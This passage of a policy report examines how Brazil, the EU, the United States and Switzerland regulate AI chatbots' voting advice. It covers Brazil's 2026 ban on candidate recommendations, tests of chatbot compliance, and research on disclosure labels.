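| Limits on campaign use | EU political advertising regulation | Only if the answer is part of a campaign or paid promotion | Yes |
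| Limits on campaign use | American state laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | Rarely | Most protect candidates |

### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which organises elections and settles disputes about them, unanimously approved the strictest of these rules on 2 March 2026, seven months before the general election. Under TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even if a user asks. They also may not express political opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly. The aim is to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' free choice, according to *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026).

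The rule does not mention referendums. Its ban on recommending how to vote might cover a referendum like Brazil's 2005 one on gun sales, but the judge who drafted the rule explained it as a ban on recommending candidates.

The ban on indirectly disfavouring anyone is very broad. If a voter asks whether a candidate has a corruption conviction, a truthful "yes" hurts that candidate. The clause has no exception for facts, so a cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to answer.

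The clause also sets no penalty. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer, explains in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that a resolution can fill in the details of existing law but can't create a new penalty. Another lawyer, Diogo Rais, told the news agency AFP that the court could order a daily fine. But no rule fixes the amount in advance, and a company could challenge it.

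The penalties for campaigns that misuse AI are much clearer. TSE (2026) quotes one of its judges warning that elected politicians can lose their seats over such abuses. That threat does not deter a foreign company whose chatbot recommends a candidate.

### What chatbots did after the ban

AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) describes a test from the weeks after the court adopted the rule. When AFP asked for the best candidates, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked them. ChatGPT ranked Romeu Zema and Tarcísio de Freitas highest, although Freitas had ruled out running for president. President Lula came between second and fifth, while his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or did not appear. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, and Google said Gemini's answers depend on users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views.

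*Boca de IA* (2026), a more systematic test by the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro, put election questions to seven chatbots before and after the ban. The table shows how many of their answers ranked or prioritised candidates.

| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
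| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase in the average, so the increase does not show that the ban backfired. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77% to 74%. Meta AI had blocked election questions in March, and Meta switched it to a new model in April. Each chatbot also received only 12 questions in May, one of them about voting machines, so a single answer could change its score by about nine points.

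The institute counted rankings by any criterion. Claude declined to name the best presidential candidate but then listed the leading names in the polls. Grok went much further when asked about crime, giving a "practical recommendation" to regard Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence. Asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called Freitas the strongest name and cited odds from a prediction market. A voter may want to know who leads the polls, but that doesn't tell her who would govern best. A rule that treats Claude's answer like Grok's gives companies little reason to distinguish between reporting polls and recommending a candidate.

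In July, the court ordered large providers, generally those with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, to submit compliance plans by 16 August (TSE, 2026). Chatbot providers had to describe their technical barriers to voting recommendations and how often they would test them before and during the election. The court could order an audit instead of relying on a company's own statement, but specific test results would stay confidential.

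A company that submitted no plan could be named on the court's website, sent direct requests for information and barred from registering to carry paid political content. The bar would have little effect on OpenAI, which already refuses political advertising. Companies had at least ten working days to answer each request, and the first round of voting was only seven weeks after the deadline for the plans. The public version of OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026) is dated the day of the deadline.

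Reports from the last weeks before the vote give conflicting accounts of how chatbots behaved. In August, the campaign group Ekō found that chatbots made errors about the election and sometimes suggested candidates, according to Lopes's *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (2026). On 2 September, the court's disinformation unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior". According to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026), that assessment was too generous, because a study of eight chatbots showed that the right prompt could still get an endorsement.

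Two days before the first round, a survey by the Brazilian research institution FGV found that chatbots avoided recommending candidates. But 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro named Lula first, according to *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026). Caparroz points out that this is not evidence of a political preference. It does show how hard a ban on prioritising candidates is to apply, since every list has to put someone first. Chatbots could randomise the order.

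No Brazilian court appears to have fined an AI company for a voting recommendation in the 2026 election. Chatbots seem to have been more careful in October than in April, but the tests used different questions and some companies had changed their models, so it is unclear how much the ban contributed. Neisser predicted in March that the court would probably not have a working relationship with companies such as OpenAI in time for the vote.

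The court also has an AI assistant, ChatVote, which answers questions about polling places, the electoral calendar and other services. In October the court offered ChatVote to regional courts for their websites, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026). The tool gives voters a better source on logistics but doesn't help them decide how to vote.

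### What "intended" means in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible.

Whether the list covers ChatGPT depends on the word "intended". The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost any task and forbids campaigns from using it for mass political messages. ChatGPT therefore probably doesn't become a high-risk system when a voter asks it about a rent cap. On this reading, a company could avoid the duties by wording such materials carefully, even if millions of people asked its chatbot how to vote.

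OpenAI could change that by advertising ChatGPT as a way to decide how to vote, because the advertisement would count as evidence of the chatbot's intended purpose. A feature that only shows polling places would not have this effect, because it helps people vote without influencing which side they choose.

Voting assistants are more likely to count as high-risk, because their builders want to affect how people vote, if only by informing them. A balanced assistant falls under the Act's high-risk list if "influencing" means any effect on voting behaviour, but not if it means pushing voters towards one side. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. An assistant that works out a voter's political preferences to recommend a vote probably profiles that voter. A company that builds such an assistant on someone else's general-purpose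 model can itself become responsible for the high-risk duties.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as elections, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Other parts of the Act apply to general-purpose chatbots whatever their intended purpose. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies that make the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for these companies lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. This could cover a model that deceives voters on a large scale, but probably not one that is slightly biased against a single ballot measure.

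### Two other EU laws

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and electoral processes. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Google Search and Bing already have these duties, which also cover the AI summaries in their results.

ChatGPT's legal position is less clear. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the duties apply only after the Commission designates the service, and it was still assessing ChatGPT at the end of 2025. If it designates only the search function, the duties might cover an answer about a referendum that draws on web pages but not one that relies only on the model's training. Voters often can't tell which kind of answer they are getting.

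The Hungarian tests, in which ChatGPT and Gemini often recommended the wrong party, have led to calls for the EU to enforce its rules. Even full enforcement would not guarantee good advice, because the Digital Services Act requires companies to look for risks and take reasonable measures against them, but doesn't require every recommendation to fit the voter's views.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025 and covers referendums. It requires each advertisement to carry a label showing who paid for it and which vote it concerns. An ordinary ChatGPT answer about a referendum is not political advertising, because nobody paid for it and no campaign is behind it. A campaign that runs its own chatbot, or pays for a favourable answer, would probably have to identify itself. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than apply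 the new rules, so voters there may now see fewer labelled messages.

### American law and the free speech objection

American election laws on AI mostly cover what campaigns and their supporters publish. More than half of states restrict political deepfakes or require labels on them, usually to protect candidates from fake recordings shortly before an election. California also requires campaign committees to label advertisements made with AI.

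An older Californian law, in force since 2019, comes closer to covering private conversations. It forbids using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about its artificial identity. A campaign chatbot that posed as a neighbour could break this law, but ChatGPT is presented as an AI. No American state appears to have banned chatbots from recommending a vote.

Courts have already rejected some of the narrower laws. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes after several plaintiffs, including the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged them. One law required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive posts. The judge ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The other law restricted the distribution of deceptive election content, and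 the judge ruled that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Section 230 would probably protect a chatbot company less than a site that hosts other people's posts, because the chatbot writes the answer itself. The free speech objection to a law against voting recommendations is more serious, because such a law would single out political advice, which the First Amendment protects especially strongly. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence certain referendums. If a bank may tell voters to reject an income tax, an AI company can argue that it may do the same through its chatbot. Voters can also claim a right to receive the advice they asked for.

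One reply is that a chatbot has no opinions to express. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But that case concerned a teenager's death after long conversations with chatbot characters. A company that trains its system to follow a published policy on political answers can argue more convincingly that the output reflects its editorial choices.

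A ban like Brazil's would therefore probably fail in an American court, but narrower rules have a better chance. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted that states may ban messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. Even this exception may not cover the most common chatbot errors, such as giving an outdated deadline, because they are not intended to mislead.

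The objection also applies outside the United States. A government that decides which answers are unfair to a politician can suppress criticism of itself. An independent court is a safer judge than a minister, but a vague law still encourages companies to remove accurate information. A rule against giving false polling hours carries much less of this risk, because anyone can check the official notice.

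### The gap in the Swiss draft law

Switzerland's constitution protects voters' right to form their opinions freely. Courts can annul a vote after serious misinformation, as they did with the 2016 vote on married couples' taxes, where the government had supplied a wrong figure. They apply a stricter test to misinformation from non-government sources, which must be serious, come too late for voters to get reliable information elsewhere, and very probably have affected the result. A person who challenged a vote over AI answers would struggle to prove that they met this test, because the answers are private.

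The government's draft law on communication platforms and search engines went out for public consultation in October 2025. It would apply to services that about a tenth or more of the population uses each month, and would require them to label advertisements, among other duties. Google's search engine would easily meet the threshold.

However, the draft doesn't explicitly cover AI summaries. A rule written for search engines that rank other people's pages may not fit text that the search engine generates. General-purpose chatbots fit even less well, since they are neither ordinary search engines nor places where users publish posts.

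Parliament could close the gap by defining search results to include AI-written answers and by naming in the law chatbots that use the web to answer questions. Access for researchers would be especially useful, since AlgorithmWatch CH had trouble collecting summaries about the population initiative. A right to test the systems would make bias easier to measure without giving the government power to decide what counts as a balanced answer.

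### Which disclosures would change a vote?

A disclosure rule is easier to defend against the free speech objection than a ban, because the voter still gets the answer. But American courts limit disclosure rules too. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Courts are more willing to accept rules that require disclosure in paid political advertising or of plain facts about commercial products.

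A notice is useful only if it contains information that could change the voter's decision. Suppose a chatbot advises a tenant to vote No on a 3% cap on rent increases.

| What the notice discloses | Example | When it could change her vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | "An AI system wrote this answer." | She thought a person had written it |
| Sources | "This forecast comes from the landlords' association." | She would discount the association's claims |
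| Sponsorship | "A property company pays for this assistant." | The sponsor wants something different from what she wants |
| Known error rate | "In tests, one in three answers about the effects of measures was wrong." | She would do better on her own |

A tenant using ChatGPT already knows it is AI, so she learns nothing from the first notice. The notice matters more for a text message, a phone call or an official summary, but even then it may not reduce the message's influence. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. Some participants saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw one naming a human expert, and some saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone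 who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the arguments were. This reaction is reasonable unless an argument relies on facts that the reader can't check, because a good argument for a rent cap doesn't become worse when an AI writes it.

Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled text. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. If a law required labels only on AI-written political text, voters might similarly put too much trust in everything else. The effect may not carry over, though, because an AI label doesn't mean that a claim is false.

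Source links help careful voters but reassure many who never open them. The notice in the table names the landlords' association next to the forecast, so the tenant can discount the claim without clicking on anything. A list of 20 links at the end of the answer would contain more information but would probably influence her less.

Disclosing sponsorship is more likely to change a decision. In the 1988 Californian insurance votes, poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much more like well-informed ones. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that in candidate elections, information about donors reduced the influence of attack advertisements by outside groups. Disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade has also reduced its influence in experiments.

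A useful sponsorship notice for a general-purpose chatbot would include the chatbot company's own stake in the vote. If a measure would tax data centres, for example, voters should learn that the company would have to pay the tax.

Voters could use an assistant's error rates to decide when not to defer to it, provided the rates cover the kind of question they are asking. Suppose 80% of an assistant's test questions concern voting logistics, and it gets 96% of them right. The other 20% concern the effects of ballot measures, and it gets 66% right. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%. A voter who would judge a measure's effects correctly 70% of the time on her own might defer to the assistant if she saw only the 90% figure, although it is less reliable than she is on that question. If she also saw the 66% figure, she would rely on her own judgement.

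Such notices would also need the test date, the language and the version of the system, because accuracy can change with any of them. No experiment appears to have tested whether voters would use such figures well. The AI Act comes closest to requiring accuracy figures. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. But those instructions are for the organisations that deploy the systems, so a voter might never see them. The duty also won't apply to a general-purpose chatbot outside the high-risk list.
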